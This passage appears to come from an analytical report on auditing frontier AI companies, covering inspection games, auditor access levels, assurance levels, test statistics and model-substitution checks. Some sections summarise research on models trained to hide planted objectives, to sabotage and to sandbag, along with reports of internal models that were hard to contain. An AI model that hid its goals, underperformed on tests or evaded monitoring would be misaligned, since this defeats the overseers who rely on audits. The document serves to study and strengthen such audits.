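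Very large penalties have other drawbacks. Judges and juries hesitate to impose them, and tend to consider the defendant's wealth rather than its chance of escaping punishment. In an early summary of their research, also called *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales warn that higher fines may bankrupt the few companies that get caught and so weaken political support for environmental protection. They would rather improve the flow of information, for instance by rewarding whistleblowers and taxing secret settlements.

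A $3 million fine gives Pellworth little reason to hide anything, but it also gives Pellworth no reason to run the tests, so the risk of concealment is not an argument for small penalties. A large penalty does more good if somebody also makes concealment harder.

### What an audit changes

An audit can raise the chance of detection and shorten the delay, but it cannot raise a fine that the law has capped. Pellworth still saves $40 million by skipping the tests. The table shows each effect on the company, assuming a penalty of $100 million and a return of 10% a year.

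| Situation | Chance of detection | Years until payment | What the penalty weighs today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 10% | 5 | $6.2 million |
| The audit only speeds things up | 10% | 1 | $9.1 million |
| The audit only finds more | 50% | 5 | $31.0 million |
| The audit does both | 50% | 1 | $45.5 million |
| The audit does both, but the law caps the penalty at $3 million | 50% | 1 | $1.4 million |

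With these numbers, the audit deters Pellworth only if it makes detection both more likely and faster. In the last row, the auditor is just as good, but Pellworth has no financial reason to avoid the harm.

The speed of punishment can matter as much as its certainty when the delay is long. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had paid ten years sooner, the penalties would have had a 1984 value of $255 million, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of being caught was below 7.4%. If it had paid twenty years sooner, the chance would have had to be below 3%. The tap-water test results existed in 1984, and an outsider with the right to read them and report them to someone with the power to act could have shortened the delay by most of two decades.

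But an audit shortens only the time until somebody discovers the conduct. Internal investigations, motions and appeals helped DuPont put off paying most of the money for roughly sixteen years after the first information about PFOA came out in the early 2000s. To remove the reward for stalling, Shapira and Zingales propose that courts add compound interest to damages for the years a case takes. If that interest matched the company's own return, the company would gain nothing by waiting. American courts usually award simple interest, if they award any.

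### Why random audits can deter without checking everything

So far we have assumed that the chance of detection is fixed. In reality the auditor chooses how often to look and the company chooses how to behave, and each tries to guess what the other will do. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains the simplest inspection game with ticket inspectors in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and checking a passenger costs the transport company €1.50. If inspectors check everybody, everybody buys a ticket, and the company pays for checks that catch no one. If it then stops checking, passengers stop paying. Neither situation lasts, because in each one side can do better by changing its behaviour.

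The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is a mixture. Inspectors check just often enough that a passenger gains nothing by cheating:

chance of a check = fare / fine = €3 / €60 = 5%

And passengers cheat just often enough that checking pays for itself:

share who cheat = cost of a check / fine = €1.50 / €60 = 2.5%

If passengers without a ticket have a 5% chance of a €60 fine, they lose €3 on average, which is the price of a ticket. So inspectors can ignore 95% of passengers and nearly everyone still pays. The same calculation applies to a company, with its gain in place of the fare and its penalty in place of the fine. If Pellworth saves $40 million by skipping a model's tests and would lose $110 million if caught, the auditor has to examine each model with a probability of about 36% for the expected penalty to match the saving.

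Some cheating always remains in this equilibrium, because an inspector who never caught anyone would stop looking. Raising the penalty may not reduce it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" in which auditors check less often when the penalty goes up, and the amount of cheating depends only on what the auditors themselves gain and lose. Munich avoids the paradox because the transport company keeps the fines, so a higher fine gives it more reason to check. An auditor who earns the same fee whatever the result has no such incentive. In laboratory experiments, inspectors do check less when penalties rise, but the people they inspect respond to the penalty more than the theory predicts.

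An inspector can do better by announcing a strategy and sticking to it, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) describe in *Inspection games*. If a law or contract obliges the auditor to examine 40% of models whatever happens, Pellworth can no longer hope that the auditor will examine fewer after a few clean years. Since 40% is above the 36% at which cheating breaks even, Pellworth does best to test every model.

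The auditor should announce the rate at which it examines models, but not which models it will pick. Suppose Pellworth trains five models a year, and the auditor always examines the two that go on public sale. Pellworth tests those two, skips the tests on the three that only its staff use, and saves $120 million without any risk. With the same amount of work, the auditor could instead draw two of the five at random after Pellworth has finished with them. Skipping any model's tests would then bring a 40% chance of losing $110 million. That expected loss of $44 million exceeds the $40 million saved, so Pellworth would run all five sets of tests.

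Predictability also weakened ticket inspections in Munich. Avenhaus notes that the city's real fares and fines roughly fitted his formula, yet the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised them before they could start checking. Similarly, a company that knows the date of an audit can tidy its records beforehand. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI companies have removed people's data from their models, assumes that neither side can see the other's move, because real audits are often unannounced.

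Auditors can also miss faults in the controls they examine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those. The chance of catching a given fault is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%. Over three yearly audits it rises to 69%, since the fault escapes all three only 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 = 31% of the time. The same work recommends spotting more than 80% of the faults, for example with automated checks, or choosing the eight controls better, rather than hiring more auditors.

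The 69% figure is correct only if each audit has an independent chance of catching the fault. If the auditor's method cannot detect a fault, repeating the audit won't help. And if the auditor finds a fault only in the third year, it could already have been causing harm for two years.

Random audits can be more likely to check some models than others. Avenhaus points out that inspectors should look hardest where cheating is most profitable, and should expect to find most of it there. If one of Pellworth's models would cost $80 million to test and another $40 million, and the penalty is the same for both, the auditor has to be twice as likely to examine the first to deter Pellworth equally from skipping either test.

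## What the auditor must be allowed to see

Random selection deters Pellworth only if the auditor chooses from a complete list of its models. If Pellworth trains six models and reports five, the auditor cannot choose the sixth. An auditor's access can range from the public product to private conversations with employees, and each kind of access exposes different misconduct.

### Access to the model

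Anyone can examine the public product. An auditor with an ordinary account can expose harmful product design, for example by posing as a lonely teenager on a companion app. The auditor can also expose some misreporting if repeating a test from the system card gives a very different result. Most outside evaluators get only this access, according to Brundage and colleagues. But the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Limits on the number of questions can also leave the auditor with too few answers for reliable statistics.

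Special query access lets the auditor test a model without its safeguards. Before release, the developer can switch off the filters or provide a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training in refusing harmful requests. If the public model won't explain how to make a dangerous virus, the auditor can find out whether it lacks the ability or the safeguards are blocking the answer. The auditor can also rerun the company's own tests on the version the company used, which can expose misreported results that testing the public product would miss.

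Both are forms of black-box access, in which the auditor can only ask questions and read the output. Rare behaviour is hard to find this way. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. But a language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text before it picks one. An auditor who can read these probabilities can multiply those for each successive piece of the dangerous answer to get 1 in 10,000 directly, at least for one exact wording. Charnock and colleagues class access to these probabilities as grey-box access, meaning a limited view of the model's inner workings.

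With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights and internal calculations and can train it further. Developers often suppress a harmful ability without removing it, and further training can reveal this. If a little extra training brings back the ability to help with a virus, Pellworth's claim that its model is harmless is true only until somebody steals the weights. A black-box audit could easily miss that the claim is misleading.

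### The dispute over black-box audits

In early 2024, the known outside audits of leading models relied mainly on queries. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such audits could not support confident conclusions. An auditor can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but cannot prove that there is none, because a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. The choice of questions also biases the result, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

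Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that flatters its users' political views. An auditor who can only query the model can argue that it doesn't do this only by collecting conversations in which it doesn't seem to. An auditor with white-box access can train a simple classifier to guess a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't adapt its answers to them. This is better evidence, but the classifier may also fail because it is a poor one. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

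*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and test the system itself rather than a description of it. The claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice goes too far, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and the company can change the system afterwards. The remaining disagreement with Casper and colleagues is fairly small, since both sides think queries are useful and accept that some audits need more than black-box access.

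Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, suggest giving auditors black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for a step change or when the decision to deploy depends on the audit's result. They believe these levels fit the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

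They also treat time as part of access. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they find only obvious problems.

For much of the misconduct an audit is supposed to catch, even unlimited time with the model is of little use. The weights contain no record of when Pellworth ran its tests, how many employees could copy the model, or whether anybody was watching it overnight. An auditor also needs access to this kind of information, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access.

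### Access to the company

An auditor who can see the training data and methods can detect misreported results. If the questions from a test were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and a good score means little. The auditor can also detect harmful product design. An auditor who sees only the app may notice that it keeps teenagers talking, but not that Pellworth rewarded the model during training for longer conversations.

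Compute records show what the company's chips were doing, which helps the auditor look for models the company did not mention. Suppose Pellworth has 100,000 chips, which together can run for 876 million hours a year. If its declared work accounts for 800 million, the auditor should ask about the other 76 million, which is enough to run 35,000 chips for three months and could produce another frontier model. There may be an innocent explanation, since chips break down or stand idle. Without these records, the auditor could miss an undeclared model, along with any risky use of it and any tests Pellworth skipped.

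Governance documents include board minutes, decision logs, incident reports and lists of who can open which files. They can expose all five kinds of misconduct and are often the only evidence of skipped tests, weak security or what managers knew about a harmful product. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public interface well while leaving the servers that hold its model weights exposed. An auditor who tests only the interface would wrongly report that security is good.

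Documents can also show how a company's private view differs from its public one. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version. METR also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's findings in a later report. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement sounded more certain than the private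 one, though it wasn't false, and a reader needed both versions to notice the difference.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that documentation describes intended designs, which may differ from what is actually running. Staff interviews can reveal these differences. An engineer can tell the auditor that researchers were using a model two weeks before its official approval, or that everyone shares one password. Interviews can give leads on any of the five kinds of misconduct, but the auditor needs records to confirm them. Without interviews, the auditor will not learn of pressure that nobody wrote down. At a company like DuPont, where a lawyer taught employees what not to write, the records could leave out most of what happened.

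### Models used only inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November 2026 article on the news site Axios, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

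Keeping a model inside the company would make it harder for criminals to use, but the model could still do harm. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for its own use of models.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claims by signing up for an account and asking the model questions. If companies stop releasing their best models, an audit triggered by a release will never cover those models. Even when a model is released, staff may have used it for months before the audit starts. Pellworth's audit has to cover the period before the first employee uses the model, because the company promised to run its tests then.

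Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of judging a company by its flagship model alone. A developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. An auditor who correctly finds the flagship safe may still give readers the wrong idea about the company.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

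Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, by query, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Most of what the company states |
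| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; compute and decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, and any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
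| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level. If Pellworth states in writing that it tested its model before internal use, an AAL-1 auditor will probably accept the statement unless another document plainly contradicts it.

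An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests, reads a sample of its logs, and checks that the model under audit is the one the company deploys. The auditor can then determine whether Pellworth followed its own rules for a particular release. The audit would expose the skipped tests if the model is in the sample and the logs are genuine, but it would probably miss a model that Pellworth had deliberately left off its list.

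At AAL-3, the auditor reviews major decisions as the company makes them, and can conclude that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. The auditor would very likely notice if Pellworth let its researchers start using an untested model. Someone who thinks Pellworth would cheat whenever it could could still suspect it of tampering with the monitoring.

AAL-4 is for such sceptics, and its auditors assume that the company has plenty of money and will cheat whenever it can. They might destroy a sample of chips to look for hidden modifications, and offer rewards to employees who report undeclared computing power. The auditors could then tell whether the company had kept to an agreement, even if it had tried to evade it. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control, and think that an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China may need it.

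Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-1 is useful for finding dangerous abilities, but it would do little to deter Pellworth, since the auditor takes the company's word on the point in question. AAL-2 would deter it much better, and the price seems modest compared with the $40 million Pellworth saves by skipping the tests on one model. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

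### What AAL-3 and AAL-4 still lack

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

The auditor's hardest task is confirming that the company has left out nothing important. Better accounting of computing power could limit how large a hidden training run can be. Researchers are also working on "proof-of-training" methods, which would help confirm that a model came from the training run the company declared. But an employee can walk out with a model's weights on a USB stick, and tracking computing power is unlikely to reveal this because copying a file uses almost none. Rewards for whistleblowers may work better for uncovering that sort of secret.

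Continuous monitoring is also difficult because a permanent connection into a developer's data centre could give attackers a way in. One proposed solution is a data diode, a device that lets a small amount of agreed information out but blocks incoming commands. Auditors could use it to check whether a data centre is still running an audited model rather than training a new one.

Parts of AAL-3 need no new technology. In the United States, supervisors already work inside the largest banks and nuclear plants with about as much access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a similar arrangement with a team from METR.

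### How auditors can keep secrets

Developers object that deep access will leak their secrets. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and weights. Anthropic considers information about compute and training too commercially sensitive to publish, which is one reason it shows such material to evaluators instead.

It is reasonable to worry that auditors could leak or misuse what they are given. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to its words can reveal its size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may well be a greater danger, because developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.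 Still, each auditor adds some risk.

One safeguard is to let auditors read but not copy. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes borrowing the secure rooms that intelligence agencies and the aerospace and nuclear industries use. Visitors hand in their phones, the walls block sound and electronic signals, and guards control the door. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person. A secure room protects weights well because nobody can memorise them, but it is less effective for a clever training method that can be described in two sentences.

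Splitting the team limits how much any one person knows. In company takeovers, a "clean team" reads the confidential files and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. METR sorts its information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). In an audit, however, one person may see the test dates and another the date of first use without anyone comparing them, so someone must be allowed to combine what each person has seen.

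Secure computing lets auditors run tests without holding the model. In the simplest version, the auditor develops a test on a mock model and the developer's servers run it on the real one. A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip, prevents the auditor from copying the model and the developer from seeing the test questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about its model, such as that it is the version the auditor approved, without revealing anything else. For now they take too much computation to use at scale.

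An AI model could also read a million internal messages and give the auditor a summary of any discussion of skipping a test, with the technical details left out. But the auditor would have to trust the model. If Pellworth supplies it, Pellworth also controls what the auditor learns, so the auditor should at least choose the model and check a random sample of its summaries against the original messages.

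These safeguards control what information the auditor can take away, but the company may also restrict what the auditor publishes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are but can't judge the missing evidence themselves.

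A company can also use secrecy as an excuse. Pellworth, for example, could declare its test logs a trade secret to keep auditors from seeing them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair way to settle disputes.

### When findings expire

Suppose in March an auditor finds Pellworth's new model unable to break into other computers. In April, engineers connect the model to the internet and let it run programs. The weights are the same, but the finding may no longer be true. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". Changing the filter, the standing instructions or which model answers which users can have the same effect. The problem can arise even before an audit ends. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the auditor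 has tested something other than the final product.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company as often as that part changes. Management and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or a serious incident should each trigger a separate review. A live product's settings can change any day, so software should record each change and alert the auditor when the system no longer matches what the audit covered.

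Each finding would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the filters and the tools the model can use. If one of them changed materially, the finding would lapse or be suspended until somebody reviewed it. Aviation has a somewhat similar rule, under which an organisation that no longer meets the conditions of its approval has to apply for an amended one.

But AI developers update their systems far more often than aircraft makers do, and there is no consensus on how large a change must be to matter. If every filter adjustment cancelled a finding, Pellworth would be under review all year, but if only a new model did, the April change would go unexamined. The auditor could reduce this problem by listing the important changes in advance, which for Pellworth's model would clearly include internet access.

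The auditor also has to notice when the company changes its system. Emerging techniques may let the auditor detect significant changes to a model's weights by querying it from outside, but Brundage and colleagues found little research on whether such techniques can reliably detect new filters or instructions. Until they can, the auditor has to either run monitoring software inside the company's systems or trust the company's record of its changes.

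## What tests of the model can and cannot detect

Suppose Pellworth reports in its system card that its new model broke into 20% of the computers in a practice network, and promises in its safety framework to add extra security for any model that breaks into more than 50%. An auditor with access to the model can check whether the 20% is correct and whether the model would do better if somebody tried harder to get results from it, but these questions need different tests.

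### How an auditor tests a model

The auditor first writes down what the test should measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators, recommends a precise definition that also states what the test leaves out. For example, "good at hacking" is too vague to score, but "can take control of a computer with out-of-date software, without human help" is precise enough. An auditor who tests only for that ability cannot report that up-to-date computers are safe.

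Public collections of test tasks, called benchmarks, are cheap and let the auditor compare results with other people's. But the model may have seen the questions in training, and a benchmark on which every recent model scores 98% no longer distinguishes between them. Knowing how people do on the same tasks also helps the auditor interpret a score. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment of OpenAI's latest flagship model, put the model's score on a set of difficult virology questions at about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

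The auditor then tries to get the model's best performance by finding instructions that suit it and giving it the right tools and enough time. Evaluators call this elicitation.

Another AI model usually grades the answers because human graders are slow and expensive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to check the grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The auditor also needs a rule for refusals. If a model refuses 50 of 100 tasks and solves 25 of the rest, it scores 25% if refusals count as failures and 50% if they are left out. The lower score is closer to what a member of the public could get from the model, and the higher one is closer to what the model can do. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its knowledge scores and warns that these scores don't show how much help ordinary users could get.

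Even a perfectly graded test involves some luck, because a different set of tasks would have given a different score. The usual measure of this is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of tasks the model solved and n is the number of tasks. If Pellworth's model solves 34 of the auditor's 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points. The true rate is probably within two standard errors of the result, so between about 25% and 43%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. More refined methods also estimate how difficult each question is. NIST, the American standards agency, tried one on 22 models and three benchmarks.

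Finally, the auditor compares the result with the published figure. If Pellworth's 20% also came from 100 tasks, the 14-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

But the gap doesn't prove that Pellworth lied, because the auditor may have given the model better tools. The auditor has to repeat the test with Pellworth's own settings to check the published figure, and look for the best settings to find out how dangerous the model is.

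### How weak elicitation makes a model look safe

Suppose Pellworth's 20% is an honest figure, but the model had only one attempt at each computer. A criminal can try again after a failure. If every attempt has an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 59%

That is above the 50% at which Pellworth promised extra security. Allowing more attempts raises the figure without any change to the model, and with ten attempts it is 89%. The real increase would be smaller, because a model that fails on a computer once is more likely to fail on it again.

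Differences of this size also occur in practice. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 33% of the tasks in a programming benchmark with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. Much of this effort usually goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it work in steps. In its work on how long a task AI can complete, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. An outside evaluator who has a model for one week cannot do that much tuning.

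Even when a model fails a test, the result therefore sets only a lower bound on what it can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which gave models more computing power to work on each task, treats even its own results as a conservative lower bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities, without details of how the testers elicited them, is only a claim about a test configuration. A careful auditor would write that the model failed with certain tools after three weeks of trying, rather than that it cannot do the task.

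Pellworth has little reason to try hard, since a high score would oblige it to pay for more security. Its staff can keep the score low without falsifying anything if they stop improving the scaffold while the score is well below 50%. The auditor could ask how many engineer-weeks Pellworth spent on this test and how many it spends on getting good scores on the benchmarks it advertises.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If the auditor keeps adjusting the instructions until the model solves these 100 tasks, the model may not do as well on others. The International Network wants evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the result.

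### Experiments with planted behaviour

An auditor testing a model's hacking ability knows what to look for, but a model might also have a harmful tendency that nobody has thought of. To test whether auditors can discover one, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores models' answers during training, and not to disclose this objective. The model learned about the errors partly from invented documents. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

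One model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. Their auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it could make up to ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

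| What the agent could use | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the results of an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a tool that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Some of the extra tools made the agent worse. After the honesty tool adjusted a model, the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports. In other cases the agent ignored a useful tool. One tool let it ask the model to continue a text, but when the agent had to write that text itself, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its attempts.

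The results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained each model. Averaged across tools, the agent found the behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. It usually found flattery through ordinary chat, because flattery shows up in most conversations. But one type of model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this until it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model then wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

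Allowing ten guesses is lenient, because an auditor who gave Pellworth's board ten possible hidden objectives, nine of them wrong, would not have told the board much.

A newer method does better on some of the same behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that the method worked on all seven AuditBench models in its test. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly and frequently showed the planted behaviour in the right circumstances. This is a sensible way to test whether a method works at all, but a real auditor cannot exclude models whose faults are subtle or rare.

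### Human auditors and false alarms

Anthropic tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit on five models, three of which its researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

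It produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and its overall summary left out some that contained blatant sabotage by the other two. The average scores hardly moved because the harmless models also misbehaved a bit. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A published average can hide a serious fault in the same way, so an auditor should ask for the individual conversations.

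These saboteurs did not try to hide what they were doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder experiment, in which some models scored below their real ability on certain tests, which evaluators call sandbagging. A team of testers spent 160 working hours on five models and classified one correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

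Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question still brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the testers couldn't use it to tell which models had been underperforming. That hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know how dangerous Pellworth's model is. Taylor and colleagues warn that models which underperform for other reasons may be harder to deal with, and that a single team and so few models cannot establish a detection rate.

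False alarms can be as much of a problem as missed faults. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined models with and without planted behaviours, without knowing what it was looking for. When the test instructions forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor rarely concluded that a model with no planted behaviour had none. It usually reported a vague, harmless-sounding goal that one could attribute to almost any model.

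The effect of false alarms depends on how common the fault is. Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden objective, and that a test catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 30 that have a hidden objective and 95 that don't, so a flagged model has only a 24% chance of having one. Passing the test lowers the chance from 5% to 2.3%. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but the test's results would be a poor basis for a fine or a certificate.

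*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is also unclear how well detection rates from planted behaviours apply to behaviours that arise accidentally in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because the extra training changes a small and recognisable part of the model. But a stronger agent than theirs would presumably find more. I would treat the 58% as a rough guide to one set of tools in early 2026, and would not expect it to describe an audit of Pellworth.

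### When the tested version differs from the one on sale

All these results apply to the version the auditor tested, and they can reveal little about how a product behaves in ordinary use. Volkswagen is the classic example. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The official tests accurately measured how the cars ran in a laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

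A similar case occurred in AI in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high rank on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The second-place entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation. The public could download only a different version, which came in about 30 places lower when LMArena ranked it. This was much less serious than what Volkswagen did, because Meta's announcement did call the entry experimental. LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer, and it changed its rules.

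The version can also change for good reasons. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before its public release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier models had refused all of them in the same test. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused these requests throughout. The audit worked, but anyone who read only the interim report would have had the wrong idea about the product.

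### Checking which model is answering

Customers of AI services have a similar problem, because a provider can save money by using a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an investigation in which Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them did not statistically match answers from the weights Meta had published. Some of these mismatches may have innocent causes, since a provider's settings also affect the answers.

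A simple check is to ask the same trivial question many times. Suppose the audited model, asked for a random number between 1 and 100, picks 42 in 30% of cases. The auditor asks the public service the same question 100 times and gets 42 only 12 times. The standard error is 4.6 points, so the gap of 18 points is almost four standard errors, and the model or its settings must differ. Each answer is only one token (the unit of text a model produces), so the auditor can repeat the check often.

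*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a method called LLMmap that uses eight carefully chosen questions to tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy. It also cites research concluding that checks based only on a model's output are unreliable for detecting subtle substitutions. These findings are compatible because telling a model from a slightly altered copy of itself is much harder than telling two well-known models apart.

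A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this by comparing many answers at once. When an honest provider changes settings, all the answers tend to shift a little, while a substitute model produces a few answers that look odd for the advertised model. The company reports that the method detects even a low rate of substitution with few questions and controls false alarms across a range of honest providers.

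In an audit of Pellworth, the most likely problem is that the model's configuration drifts over time while its name stays the same. Methods for telling models apart usually average out small variations within each model, but the auditor needs to detect those variations. An auditor with access to Pellworth's servers can do better by computing a checksum of the weights, a short code that will almost certainly change if even one weight is altered. The checksum doesn't cover the filters and instructions, so the auditor has to check those files as well.

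### When the model recognises the test

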